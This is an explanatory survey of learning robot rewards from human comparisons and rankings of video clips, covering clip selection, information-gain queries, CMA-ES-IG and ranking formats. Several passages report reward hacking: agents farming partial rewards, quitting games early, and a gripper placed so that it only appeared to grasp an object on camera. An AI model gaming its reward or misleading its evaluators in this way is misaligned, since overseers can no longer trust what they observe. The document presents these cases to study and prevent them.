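# Pairwise comparison and ranking of robot behaviour videos for learning from human feedback

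## Why robot behaviour is judged by comparing videos

Learning from video comparisons is a way to train a robot when nobody can specify good behaviour in advance. Annotators watch short clips of the robot and pick the better of two, or rank several from best to worst. A program then fits a function, called the reward model, to their answers. The reward model scores anything the robot does, and the robot practises until its behaviour scores highly. The method is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is now better known as a way of training chatbots.

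Most systems have annotators compare two clips at a time. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that ranking several clips provides more information but takes more mental effort. Much of the research is about when the extra information is worth the extra effort.

### The backflip problem

Hopper is a simulated robot with one leg: four body parts joined by three hinges, with a motor at each hinge. Suppose someone wants it to do a backflip. Many times a second, a control program reads the robot's position and speed and sets the force of the three motors. The rule that turns readings into motor commands is the policy, usually a neural network. One run of the robot produces a sequence of states and actions, its trajectory. Reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error, and for that it needs a reward, a number for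 each step that measures how good the step was. The sum of the rewards over a trajectory, or over a clip cut from it, is the return:

R(τ) = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_T, a_T)

Here s is the state and a is the action at each step. Some versions give later rewards less weight. Training pushes the policy towards behaviour with a higher return.

Anyone can see whether a backflip has happened. Writing a reward for one is harder. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), its researchers spent two hours on this formula:

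reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × motor work + 0.05 × backward speed)

Hopper flipped, but much less elegantly than a version trained on human comparisons. The formula has no term for a clean landing or smooth motion, and it is not obvious how to write one.

Inelegant motion is one of the milder problems with hand-written rewards. A robot rewarded only for a completed flip learns nothing from flailing at random, so designers add rewards for partial progress. A policy can then earn those rewards without ever reaching the goal, which researchers call reward hacking. Kaufmann and colleagues list agents that accumulated intermediate rewards without finishing the task, and others that quit a game early to avoid losing points. Even standard benchmarks use proxy rewards. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a simulated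 walker whose reward combines terms for staying up and moving forward with a penalty for control effort.

Such formulas can also judge behaviour differently from people watching it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues removed the penalty on large motor forces from their robot benchmarks for *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which scaled video comparison up to modern neural networks, because viewers cannot see forces. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes clip pairs in which most labellers preferred the segment with the lower true return because the other looked clumsy or indirect, even though the interface displayed both returns above the clips. With five volunteers, this is more an illustration than a measurement.

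### Why not show the robot what to do?

Demonstrations avoid the need to write a reward formula by hand. Someone steers the robot through the task, and a program either copies the behaviour or works out a reward that would explain it. Demonstrations also provide a lot of information, because every step includes an action to imitate.

On many robots, though, people are bad at demonstrating tasks. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, attributes this to the difficulty of remote control, the number of joints to coordinate and the limits of human attention. Hopper is also hard to demonstrate because no person has a body like it. A robot that learns by copying also tends to do no better than its teacher. Kaufmann and colleagues point to evidence that people often prefer a machine to behave differently from how they behave themselves, so a demonstration may not show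 what they want. A comparison requires only that the annotator recognise the better attempt, even if they could perform neither.

### Scores drift

People could also score each clip on its own, say from 1 to 5. The difficulty is that the meaning of a 3 moves.

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) found in an online experiment that people scored the same behaviour differently depending on what they had seen before. Participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal and scored each step between −50 and 50. The dogs behaved differently in the earlier episodes, but all took the same middling route in the last one. The average score for the first step of that route was 9.8 among participants who had watched a bad dog, −18.3 among those who had watched an "alright" dog, and −10.8 among those who had watched a good dog. A robot improves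 as it trains, so scores from the first hour and scores from the last may not share a scale.

*Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) reports similar evidence from a user study with physical robots. Participants who saw the cute robot second rated its cuteness 4.29 on average, compared with 3.71 among those who saw it first. The normal robot's average was lower among those who saw it second, at 2.43 compared with 3.14. The researchers suspect that participants used the first robot as a baseline. Ratings varied a lot from person to person, so this is weaker evidence than the dog experiment.

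Annotators also differ in how they use a rating scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts both rate and compare the same 150 Chinese paintings. Agreement between the experts, measured by Kendall's W (0 for no agreement, 1 for identical rankings), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made far more comparisons than ratings (45,900 against 3,750), but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the counts.

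*To Rate or Not To Rate* (Wolfert and Kucherenko, 2021) tested pairwise comparison and rating on videos of gesturing avatars, which are closer to robot behaviour than still images are. The 100 online participants judged how human-like the avatars were. The averaged judgements had a reliability of 0.77 for pairs and 0.62 for ratings. Participants spent about 25 seconds on a page of two videos when comparing them and 31 when rating them, though part of that difference may come from the interface, which let them play both videos at once only when comparing.

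The usual explanation for these results is that a person scoring a single clip has no reference point, while a person comparing two clips can judge each against the other. Christiano and colleagues found another advantage of comparisons that does not depend on human consistency. They had a program supply the exact true return of each clip and fitted a reward model to those numbers. On the robot tasks, this worked much worse than fitting to comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varies so widely that the exact figures are hard to predict.

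There are still serious arguments for ratings. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) argue that a choice between two clips conveys only one bit, and that an annotator who sees two terrible clips can call them equal but cannot say they are terrible. Wolfert and Kucherenko make the same point about evaluation, where "better" need not mean "good". The evidence on effort conflicts. Kharyal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people found rating less demanding than comparing, but the avatar study found that comparing was slightly faster and found no reliable preference between the two.

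For training a policy, the missing absolute level is the less serious weakness, because adding a constant to the reward of every step does not change the ranking of policies if all runs have the same length. The more serious weakness is that each answer gives little information, which is the reason for asking about more than two clips at once.

### The training loop

Applied to Hopper, the procedure runs as follows.

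1. The robot acts. Its policy starts out random, so at first it mostly twitches and falls, and the computer stores the trajectories.
2. A program cuts short segments from the trajectories, renders them as clips and puts them in pairs. It may favour pairs on which several reward models disagree.
3. An annotator watches both clips and picks the one closer to a backflip. The annotator can also declare a tie or say that the two are impossible to compare, in which case the program discards the pair.
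4. The program adjusts the reward model until the clips that people preferred tend to have higher predicted returns than the clips they passed over.
5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the predicted rewards, with no person watching.
6. The better policy generates new trajectories, and the program cuts new clips from them.

Step 5 reduces the amount of human feedback the method needs. People judge a tiny part of what the robot does, and the reward model scores the rest.

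The return to step 1 matters just as much, because early clips show only early behaviour. An annotator who sees only a robot lying down or standing up can teach it that standing is better, but a policy trained on that alone may learn to stand still. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and the policy exploited what it missed. In the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. New clips let the annotator see such errors, provided that the camera shows them. OpenAI describes a robot that placed its gripper between the camera and an object and only appeared to grasp it.

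### The 2017 experiments

In 2011, two groups, led by Riad Akrour and Weiwei Cheng, independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning, which replaces numerical rewards with judgements of which behaviour or action is better. Akrour's group later learned rewards from comparisons of whole trajectories, but only on small problems and with hand-coded features.

Christiano and colleagues applied the same basic idea at a larger scale. They used neural networks for both the policy and the reward model, and had people compare clips of one to two seconds (1.5 seconds on the robot tasks) instead of whole trajectories. They report that this gave them about a hundred times as many comparisons as in Akrour's experiments for less than ten times the human work. The clip length was a compromise. The reward model learned much less per answer from single frames than from clips. It learned more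 per clip from longer clips, but less per frame, and very short clips wasted time because annotators needed a moment to understand each one.

The main test used eight simulated robot tasks, including ordinary forward hopping by Hopper, each with a true reward that was hidden from the learning program. Annotators answered 700 queries per task at three to five seconds each, or between 35 minutes and an hour per task. For comparison, the researchers trained other policies on 350, 700 or 1,400 answers from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true return, and others directly on the true reward.

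With 700 answers, the policies came close to those trained on the true reward on all the tasks, although training was less stable. With 1,400 error-free answers from the program, they did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also credits behaviour that usually leads to success. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except on the task with the Ant robot, where they were clearly better. Annotators on that task were told to put standing upright first, which proved a more useful hint than the corresponding bonus in the official reward. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 human queries each, the results were more mixed.

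Each curve for human feedback comes from a single run, while the curves for the program's feedback on the robot tasks average five runs. One of the researchers gave the human feedback on two robot tasks. The contractors who did the rest worked from explicit criteria. For Hopper, the robot's centre was supposed to move to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. The benchmark therefore shows that short comparisons can recover a known objective, but not that they can capture unstated preferences.

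The backflip task has no official reward, so the researchers answered 900 queries themselves, in less than an hour. The Hopper robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. By then it had accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. Each query compared two clips, and the 1,800 clips together lasted about 45 minutes. A second robot, Half-Cheetah, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 queries. In both cases, people judge success by watching the result.

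Nine years later, researchers still use much the same design. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, taught Hopper a double backflip in 34 minutes by letting the annotator compare groups of clips. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 comparisons of a simulated off-road robot, each tagged with the reason for the choice. When they added the learned reward to a hand-written one, the share of runs that reached the goal without a collision rose from 67.5% to 77.5%, though the test covered only four scenes and the tags may explain part of the improvement. Researchers now also use comparisons to test policies, not just to train them. In *RobotArena ∞* (2025), evaluators judge pairs of videos in which two policies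 attempt the same task from the same starting position, because numerical metrics can miss finer points of behaviour.

### A hidden value, reported with noise

To get from choices to numbers, the method needs an assumption about where the choices come from. The standard one is that an annotator has a hidden value for every clip and reports it imperfectly. In the notation of Kompatscher and colleagues, the annotator prefers clip i to clip j when

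R(i) + εᵢ > R(j) + εⱼ

where R is the hidden value and ε a random error of perception. If the two values are close, the errors often reverse the answer; if they are far apart, they rarely do. The Bradley-Terry model turns the gap between the values into a probability. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, on the grounds that people slip even on easy pairs. A random answer is right half the time, so under their model even the most lopsided pair gets a wrong answer about once in twenty.

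The argument so far assumes that the value an annotator places on a clip is stable and only the reported judgement varies. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) disputes this assumption for language data. It defines an inconsistency as a gap of at least 15 points between the scores given to two similar items, and concludes that the typical annotator routinely produces such gaps. However, similar items are not identical, and scores drift for the reasons already given, so the gaps may not reflect unstable preferences. Robot clips pose a harder problem when an annotator judges one pair by speed and the next by smoothness. No single value per clip can reproduce those answers, and a reward model that treats the conflict as noise will learn a blend of the two standards.

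## Choosing and preparing the clips

The clips partly determine which standard an annotator applies. If two clips show the same reach at different speeds, the annotator will probably judge speed. If the camera hides the gripper, the annotator has to guess. Researchers therefore have to decide how long the clips should be, how they should look and how to pair them before asking annotators to compare them.

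### Segments or whole runs

Cutting footage into short segments can yield more information, because it produces more pairs to compare and each choice conveys at most one bit, however long the clips are. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) make this argument for *SP3O*, a method that trains a policy directly on segment preferences, and add that people find short segments easier to judge. *PAWS* (2026) uses segments of fixed length because people struggle to compare long runs reliably. Whole runs also make the reward harder to learn. If an annotator prefers one three-minute run to another, the label does not show which moments made the difference, a difficulty known as credit assignment.

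On long tasks, though, segments can be hard to compare. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, trained a real robot arm to fold shorts, plate toast and set a table. If one segment shows the arm placing a plate and another shows it reaching for a cup, it is unclear which is better. The researchers therefore showed annotators complete runs instead.

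A segment also often ends before the consequences of the robot's behaviour are visible. Suppose a robot moves towards its goal in one clip and away from it in the other, at the same average distance. Most people would prefer the clip where it approaches, as Assmus and colleagues point out, but a reward based on distance gives both clips the same return. Fitting a reward model on the assumption that annotators count only the reward within each clip will then lead to a wrong inference from their answer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole runs in its simulations for this reason, although this makes credit assignment harder. If two whole runs share a start state and an end state in a deterministic environment, it makes no difference whether annotators count only what happened during the run or also the state the robot ended in.

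Assmus and colleagues express the choice of length as a formula. Suppose annotators watch N steps of footage in total, in segments of L steps. With probability 1 − δ, the error in estimating how good a policy is stays below

√(L × log(2/δ) / N) / (1 − γ) + γ^(L−1) × ν

γ is a number just below 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and ν is the largest error an annotator can make in judging what would happen after the segment ends. Longer segments raise the first term because the same footage yields fewer of them, but they lower the second because what the annotator must guess happens later and counts for less. In tests on the simulated Half-Cheetah robot with segments of 5 to 40 steps, the best length grew with the amount of footage.

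A program supplied the preferences in those tests. For human annotators, Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest clips for which answering time still rose in proportion to clip length. On their robot tasks, these clips were 15 to 60 steps long.

Comparing clips of equal length cannot show whether an extra step is good or bad in itself, because adding a constant to every step's reward changes both returns by the same amount. This matters when a robot can finish early, since it may learn to delay finishing if every step earns a small reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) therefore includes pairs in which one clip lasts three actions and the other reaches an end state sooner.

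### Camera, speed and controls

The gripper that only appeared to grasp an object exploited the camera angle, and OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues. A poor view can also change the goal. In Christiano and colleagues' pendulum task, the pendulum sometimes left the screen, and they told annotators to prefer a clip with a visible, upright pendulum to one where they could not see it. This makes staying in view part of good behaviour.

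The best camera angle depends on what the annotator has to judge. In *Best Viewpoints for External Robots or Sensors Assisting Other Robots* (Dufek, Xiao and Murphy, 2020), 31 expert operators controlled a simulated robot from 30 viewpoints. The value of a viewpoint depended on the type of task, such as reaching, passing through a space or manipulating an object. The study tested remote control, but the same probably holds for judging a video. Even with a clear view, people overlook inconspicuous features and tire when comparing many pairs, according to a preliminary study of 12 people in *FARPLS* (2024).

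Playback controls can help annotators compare clips. *MultiWorldBench* (2026), which compares computer-generated video worlds rather than robots, lets annotators play both options together, pause them and change the speed. Slow motion makes a quick grasp easier to follow but hides how quick it was. Researchers can also remove speed from the comparison. In *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (2024), Dennler, Shi and colleagues scaled every handover by a robot arm to nine seconds, so participants could not ask for one that was faster overall.

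Anything displayed beside the clips can affect the answer too. The volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* were supposed to avoid ties and consult the displayed returns when they could not decide, so some labels on close pairs may only reflect those returns.

### Starting conditions and the mix of runs

When two clips start in different situations, an annotator can mistake an easy start for good behaviour. Nayak and colleagues avoid this by comparing only runs with the same start, goal and obstacles. Christiano and colleagues did not assume they could reset the robot to any chosen state, so their clips generally began in different states. They instead told annotators, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." For the Atari games, they also told annotators to ignore how the player had got into its situation.

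The reward model needs both good and bad runs to learn what separates them. Christiano and colleagues took a quarter of their robot comparisons from an untrained policy. They collected the rest during training, at a falling rate that had halved by the two-millionth step. This gave the reward model a usable start and left some comparisons for behaviour the robot had yet to learn. Torne and colleagues add runs from the newest policy in each round, and they expect annotators' criteria to shift from completing the early stages of a task to finer details.

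The choice of which clips to pair also matters. A good run and a bad one are easy to compare, but the reward model can soon predict the answer. Two good runs are harder to compare because the choice depends on finer points. Two failures often produce a tie, which Christiano and colleagues considered useful as long as ties did not become too common.

### Random choice and disagreement

The simplest way to pick clips is at random. This needs no computation and gives a fair sample of what the robot does, but it wastes answers on pairs that the reward model already predicts correctly.

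Christiano and colleagues tried to avoid the waste by training three reward models, each on a different random resample of the answers. The program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed. Each model predicted the probability that the annotator would prefer the first clip, and the program kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would put a pair near the top of the list, but three identical predictions would not, even if all three were 0.5. The researchers called the method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

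One possible reason is that reward models can disagree about clips that a person cannot tell apart. *SENIOR* (2025) criticises selection by uncertainty in general for this, and instead picks clips that contain a lot of motion and differ clearly from each other.

### Information gain

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) takes the annotator's uncertainty into account when choosing clips. Suppose a user wants a robot to reach for a plate at some speed between 0 and 10 metres per second, and the program has no information about which. Asking the user to compare clips at 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second would split the possible speeds in half, but nobody could see the difference. Volume removal, a popular selection method at the time, produces questions like this.

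Their method describes each trajectory by a list of features, such as speed or distance from obstacles. The return is a weighted sum of the features, and the program keeps a probability distribution over the unknown weights, ω. It then looks for the query Q with the largest value of

H(q | Q) − E_ω[H(q | ω, Q)]

Here q is the annotator's answer and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits (1 for a fair coin toss, 0 for a certainty). The first term is the uncertainty about the answer given what the program has learned so far. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the annotator's weights ω were known, averaged over the values of ω that are still possible. The difference is the information gain, the amount by which the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about ω. It is largest when the program cannot predict the answer but the annotator would be sure of it.

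If the two clips are nearly identical, the annotator is equally likely to choose either one, whatever the weights are, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. In a second case, half of the possible weights make the first clip the certain winner and the other half make the second clip the certain winner. The program is just as unsure of the answer, but the annotator is certain, so the gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Volume removal gives both queries the same score, and even two identical clips get the maximum score.

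Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks with 100 simulated users. Depending on the task, these users gave an average of 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers with information gain and 5.1 to 6.0 with volume removal. They answered according to the same choice model that the program assumed, which favours information gain, but real people also rated its questions easier. Fifteen participants in two simulated tasks and 12 with a real Fetch robot each answered 15 questions from each method in random order. In the simulated tasks, participants also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from the information-gain questions.

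The formula also provides a stopping rule. The program should stop when no remaining question is worth the resources it would use, such as the annotator's time.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) keeps this principle but adds an assumption about which features the person attends to in each query. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) uses a related statistical technique to choose informative pairs in batches, so that several people can answer at once. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that information-based selection led to 8.31% higher subjective scores from real users than random selection. However, participants commented on single trajectories in words, so the figure may not apply to pairwise comparisons.

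### Why informative clips can look like no progress

A program that chooses clips to maximise information gain can learn quickly while appearing to learn nothing, because the clips it shows can all be mediocre. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Improving through Interaction*, a longer version of their 2024 paper. Such a program selects clips whose ranking it cannot predict but the annotator can give with confidence. It is least able to predict a ranking when its current estimate gives all the clips the same return, and the annotator is most certain when the clips differ as much as possible. If the possible trajectories fill a ball in feature space, with the best at one pole and the worst at the other, the clips that meet both conditions lie far apart around the equator, where all have middling return.

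As the estimate approaches the annotator's true preference, its equator approaches the true one. So the annotator keeps seeing mediocre clips, even though the program could by then produce an excellent one.

### CMA-ES-IG

Dennler and colleagues' remedy builds on CMA-ES, an older search method that needs only rankings. CMA-ES keeps a cloud of candidate points in feature space, described by its centre and its spread in each direction. After each ranking, it moves the cloud towards the preferred points and stretches it in promising directions. The clips improve, but many come from near the centre of the cloud and look alike. CMA-ES-IG adds a step that spreads them out:

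1. The program starts with a uniform belief about the annotator's weights and an initial cloud.
2. It draws a large number of candidate points from the cloud.
3. It divides them into K groups, where K is the number of clips to show, and takes the central point of each.
4. It finds the closest matching trajectories in a stored collection.
5. The annotator ranks them.
6. The program updates its belief about the weights, treating the ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining clip.
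7. It moves and reshapes the cloud, then returns to step 2 until the annotator is satisfied.

Ideally, step 3 would find the K candidates with the highest information gain, but an exact search takes far too long as K grows. Picking group centres is a shortcut that uses distance between clips as a proxy for information. The belief from step 6 is then used only to estimate the reward and no longer influences which clips the annotator sees.

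In the 2024 simulation, 100 simulated users each ranked four trajectories 30 times. Alignment measures how closely the direction of the estimated weights matches that of the true weights, with 1 as a perfect match. Quality is the average true return of the clips shown, on a scale from −1 to 1. The figures summarise each measure over the whole session.

| Method | Alignment, 8 features | 16 | 32 | Quality, 8 features | 16 | 32 |
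|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.848 | 0.606 | 0.374 | −0.001 | −0.003 | 0.003 |
| CMA-ES | 0.834 | 0.691 | 0.488 | 0.688 | 0.601 | 0.450 |
| CMA-ES-IG | 0.828 | 0.717 | 0.517 | 0.746 | 0.673 | 0.527 |

The quality figures for information gain confirm the argument about the equator. Neither method was consistently better at learning the weights. The 2026 version reports slightly different figures and adds a test with four features, where information gain reached an alignment of 0.928 and CMA-ES-IG reached 0.882. Information gain was significantly better with four and eight features, and CMA-ES-IG was significantly better with 16 and 32. CMA-ES-IG was also much faster. With 32 features, it chose a query in about 5 milliseconds, while information gain took more than 6 seconds.

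The 2026 version also tests four more realistic simulated tasks with four features each, and concludes that CMA-ES-IG's accuracy is within 0.03 of the alternatives. For the task of choosing a robot's voice, however, the main text puts CMA-ES-IG's alignment 0.051 below that of information gain, while the appendix gives the same gap as 0.015.

In the user study, 14 people aged 19 to 32 taught two robots, watching them in person rather than on video. A JACO arm handed them a marker, a cup and a spoon, and a small tabletop robot called Blossom made happy, sad and angry gestures. Each person used all three methods on both robots and ranked three trajectories at a time.

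| Average rating | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (0–8) | 5.13 | 4.87 | 5.50 |
| Robot seemed to adapt (0–8) | 4.48 | 4.69 | 5.18 |
| Overall preference (0–2) | 0.63 | 0.89 | 1.48 |

Participants found CMA-ES-IG significantly easier than CMA-ES, but not significantly easier than information gain, which also spreads its clips out. They rated CMA-ES-IG more adaptive than the other two methods and preferred it to both. A button in the interface showed the robot's predicted best behaviour at any time, so participants could have checked the robot's progress under every method. They still rated information gain the least adaptive, though the papers do not report how often anyone pressed the button.

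The 2026 paper reports the same 14 participants, so it is not a replication. The study also does not show that CMA-ES-IG learned people's preferences more accurately, since nobody knows their true weights. The arm used four features and Blossom six, and information gain did better in simulation with so few features. The study is better evidence about the experience of teaching a robot than about how well the robot learned.

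### How many clips at once

Dennler and colleagues gave simulated users four trajectories per ranking but gave people only three, because of the limits of working memory. Adding clips lets a ranking convey more information, but it also makes the closest clips more similar in quality. K clips have K! possible orders, so a full ranking can convey at most log₂(K!) bits. If the clips' quality scores are drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the average gap between the two closest scores is 1/(K² − 1).

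| Clips shown | Possible orders | Most information (bits) | Average smallest gap in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.6 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 24 | 4.6 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 720 | 9.5 | 0.03 |

Ranking four clips instead of two raises the maximum information per clip watched from 0.5 bits to about 1.1. But the gap between the two closest clips in the ranking shrinks faster than the number of clips grows, and a near-tie adds little information however long the annotator thinks about it. Dennler and colleagues show in their appendix that one close pair is enough to leave the annotator unsure of the full order, even if the other clips are easy to place.

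Viewing time also grows with the number of clips. Watching three nine-second handovers in sequence takes 27 seconds without replays, far longer than Christiano and colleagues' annotators needed for a whole query. An interface can reduce the burden by asking only for the best clip, by inserting new clips one at a time into a sorted list, or by suggesting groups to compare, as Kompatscher and colleagues do.

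Choosing clips that differ more from one another, as CMA-ES-IG does, makes near-ties less likely but cannot prevent them. The candidates usually become more alike as the search gets closer to what the annotator wants, so three clips may be harder to tell apart at the end of a session than at the start.

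## Asking for a choice, a best pick or a full ranking

Suppose a robot arm tries four times to put a mug on a shelf. In clip A, it sets the mug down upright without touching anything else. In clip B, it also sets the mug down upright but knocks over a glass on the way. In clip C, the mug tips over on the shelf. In clip D, the arm stops short with the mug still in its gripper. An annotator who thinks A is best, followed by B, C and D, can report this in several ways, and the program learns a different amount from each.

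### Choosing between two clips

In a forced choice, the annotator sees two of the clips and clicks the better one. Either of the two possible answers gives the program one preference pair. Four clips form six pairs, so comparing every pair takes six queries.

A tie button adds a third answer, and some interfaces also have a "can't tell" button. A tie should mean that the annotator found both clips about equally good, so the reward model should give them similar returns. "Can't tell" should mean that the annotator could not judge, perhaps because the arm hid the mug, so the program can only drop the pair. *EZCAM* (2026), which trains a camera to find better shots, kept the two answers separate when 37 people each compared 60 pairs of camera frames. Of the 2,220 answers, 462 were "similar" and 149 were "cannot judge", which a single button would have mixed together.

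People need a tie button most when the clips are similar. In *DAPPER* (2025), participants compared robot behaviours against a fixed target, so each pair had a correct answer. They called about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable, but none of the clearly different ones. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time, even on the most similar pairs. If they had guessed at random on the pairs they called indistinguishable, accuracy on the most similar pairs could have fallen to about 62%.

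Skipping unclear pairs can also hurt learning. In *CLARIFY* (2025), a standard reward-learning method did worse when a simulated annotator skipped them, presumably because each skip used up a query without producing a label. *CLARIFY* addresses this by choosing pairs that are easier to tell apart.

Another option is to force a choice and ask how sure the annotator is. *Long-Term Composition of Human-Object Interactions* (2026) did this with animations of people doing everyday tasks. Participants marked each choice as clear, subtle or a near-guess. They preferred the new system to its stronger rival in 89.5% of the clear judgements, 67.2% of the subtle ones and 51.8% of the near-guesses. The near-guesses split almost evenly, as ties would, but the program can still use any weak preference they contain.

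### Picking from four, or ranking them all

With all four clips on the screen, the annotator can pick the best. Choosing A implies three preference pairs: A over B, A over C and A over D. It gives no information about the order of the other three. Bıyık describes a variant for preferences that change during a task, in which the next set of clips starts from the state where the chosen clip ended.

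If the annotator also picks the worst clip, D, the program gains two more pairs, B over D and C over D, for a total of five. Survey researchers call this best-worst scaling. It does not compare the two middle clips, B and C. That missing pair can be important, as it is here, because one clip shows a success and the other a failure.

A full ranking of four clips orders all six pairs. Allowing ties lets the annotator rank clips as equal, which is useful when two attempts fail in different ways. An annotator who cannot say whether a tipped mug is better than an undelivered one can rank A first, B second, and C and D joint third. This gives five preference pairs and one tie.

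| Format | Example of what the program records | Possible answers | Preference pairs implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice between two | A over B | 2 | 1 |
| Choice with a tie | A over B | 3 | 1, or none for a tie |
| Choice with a tie and "can't tell" | A over B | 4 | 1, or none |
| Best of four | A best | 4 | 3 |
| Best and worst of four | A best, D worst | 12 | 5 |
| Full ranking of four | A, B, C, D | 24 | 6 |
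| Ranking of four with ties | A, B, then C and D level | 75 | 0 to 6 |

For K clips, the best pick implies K − 1 pairs, best and worst 2K − 3, and a full ranking K(K − 1)/2.

These counts make the longer formats look better than they are, because pairs from the same answer are not independent. If an annotator compared the four clips in six separate queries, there would be 2⁶ = 64 possible sets of answers. Only 24 of those fit a single ranking, and the other 40 contain a loop, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A ranking cannot contain a loop, which keeps some contradictions out of the data but also hides any doubts that would have produced them. One mistake can also affect several pairs. If the annotator accidentally picks the third-best of four clips as the best, two of the three implied pairs are wrong, whereas a mistake in a forced choice affects only one.

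People who aren't allowed to report a tie can end up choosing "I don't know" instead. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026, written in 2022), Ou, Mayer and colleagues gave 360 people one of six interfaces for judging either text summaries or colour-adjusted photographs. In the summary task, people who had to rank without ties ticked "I don't know" significantly more often than people who could use ties. Some of them probably meant to report a tie. The pattern was weaker for photographs. Allowing ties helps only if the learning method can use them. The researchers' method could not represent ties, so they discarded those answers.

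Whatever the format, the program should store which clip the annotator chose, not just its position on the screen. *EZCAM* randomised the order of the pairs and the side each frame appeared on, so that a habit of clicking on the left would not favour one kind of frame.

### A ranking screen with six videos

In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) asked people to rank videos of a real robot. They recorded a Fetch robot putting a banana on one of three shelves in 351 ways, varying the shelf, the speed, the grip on the banana and its final position. Pandemic rules kept participants out of the laboratory, so 26 people ranked the clips online in groups of two. Each group answered 40 queries, and the program picked one of the two people at random to answer each query.

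Each query showed six videos, and the participant clicked on the best, then the best of those left, and so on down to the worst. An "Undo" button took back a selection, and a "Sync" button restarted all six videos together. The resulting ranking had no ties and implied 15 preference pairs, so a group's 40 rankings implied 600.

The clicking procedure matches the researchers' statistical model, Plackett-Luce, which also treats a ranking as repeated choice of the best remaining clip. But participants may not think in that order. They might notice the worst clip first, or separate the successes from the failures, before clicking through the clips from best to worst.

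The researchers wanted the program to learn from two people with different preferences without being told whose answer was whose. They showed as many as six clips because that is the smallest number for which their theory guarantees this is possible. They acknowledge that separating many more sets of preferences would require longer rankings, which could take too much time.

### Watching and remembering

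Six videos are harder to compare than six photographs, which a person can look back and forth between on one screen. The event that matters in each video may last only half a second. If all six play at once, the annotator can follow one or two closely and will miss much of what happens in the others. If they play one after another, the annotator has to remember the early ones, and with eight-second clips the first ends 40 seconds before the last.

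People are likely to remember events better than the quality of a movement. It is easier to recall which clip showed the robot knocking over a glass than whether the third clip was slightly smoother than the fifth. Annotators can therefore often place an obvious failure or success after one viewing, but need to replay the clips in the middle. Someone who skips the replays still has to give a complete ranking, and it won't show which positions were guesses.

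A sync button lets the annotator compare the same moment in several clips. It works best when the robots move at similar speeds. If one arm is twice as fast as another, it will be placing the banana while the slower one is still reaching for it. To compare the placements, the annotator has to pause the faster clip or watch the two in turn.

After watching six clips once, an annotator who wants to check each neighbouring pair in the provisional order has to replay five pairs side by side. An interface can make this easier by moving the clips into their current order as the annotator ranks them, so that closely ranked clips sit next to each other, and by letting the annotator replay just two. Comparing only two clips avoids most of these problems, because the annotator can watch both at once or go straight from one to the other.

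### Measuring how much better

None of the basic formats records how strong a preference is. A full ranking of the mug clips puts B above C and C above D, but it doesn't show whether B is far better than C or only slightly better. This matters when a robot has to trade one goal against another, such as speed against the risk of a spill.

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, replaced the choice between two clips with a slider. One end means a strong preference for the first clip, the other end a strong preference for the second, and the middle means no preference. The slider runs from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, giving 21 possible answers instead of two or three. Without errors, the model predicts that a person comparing clips P and Q will set the slider to

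(R(P) − R(Q)) / (α × δ)

and will stop at the end of the scale if the result goes beyond −1 or 1. Here R is the return, and δ is the largest gap in return between any two trajectories the robot could show. The number α, which lies between 0 and 1, describes how readily the person uses the ends of the slider. Suppose δ is 10 and P is better than Q by 2. A person with α = 0.5 sets the slider to 0.4, while a more cautious person with α = 1 sets it to 0.2. The program estimates α together with the reward, since otherwise it would mistake caution for indifference.

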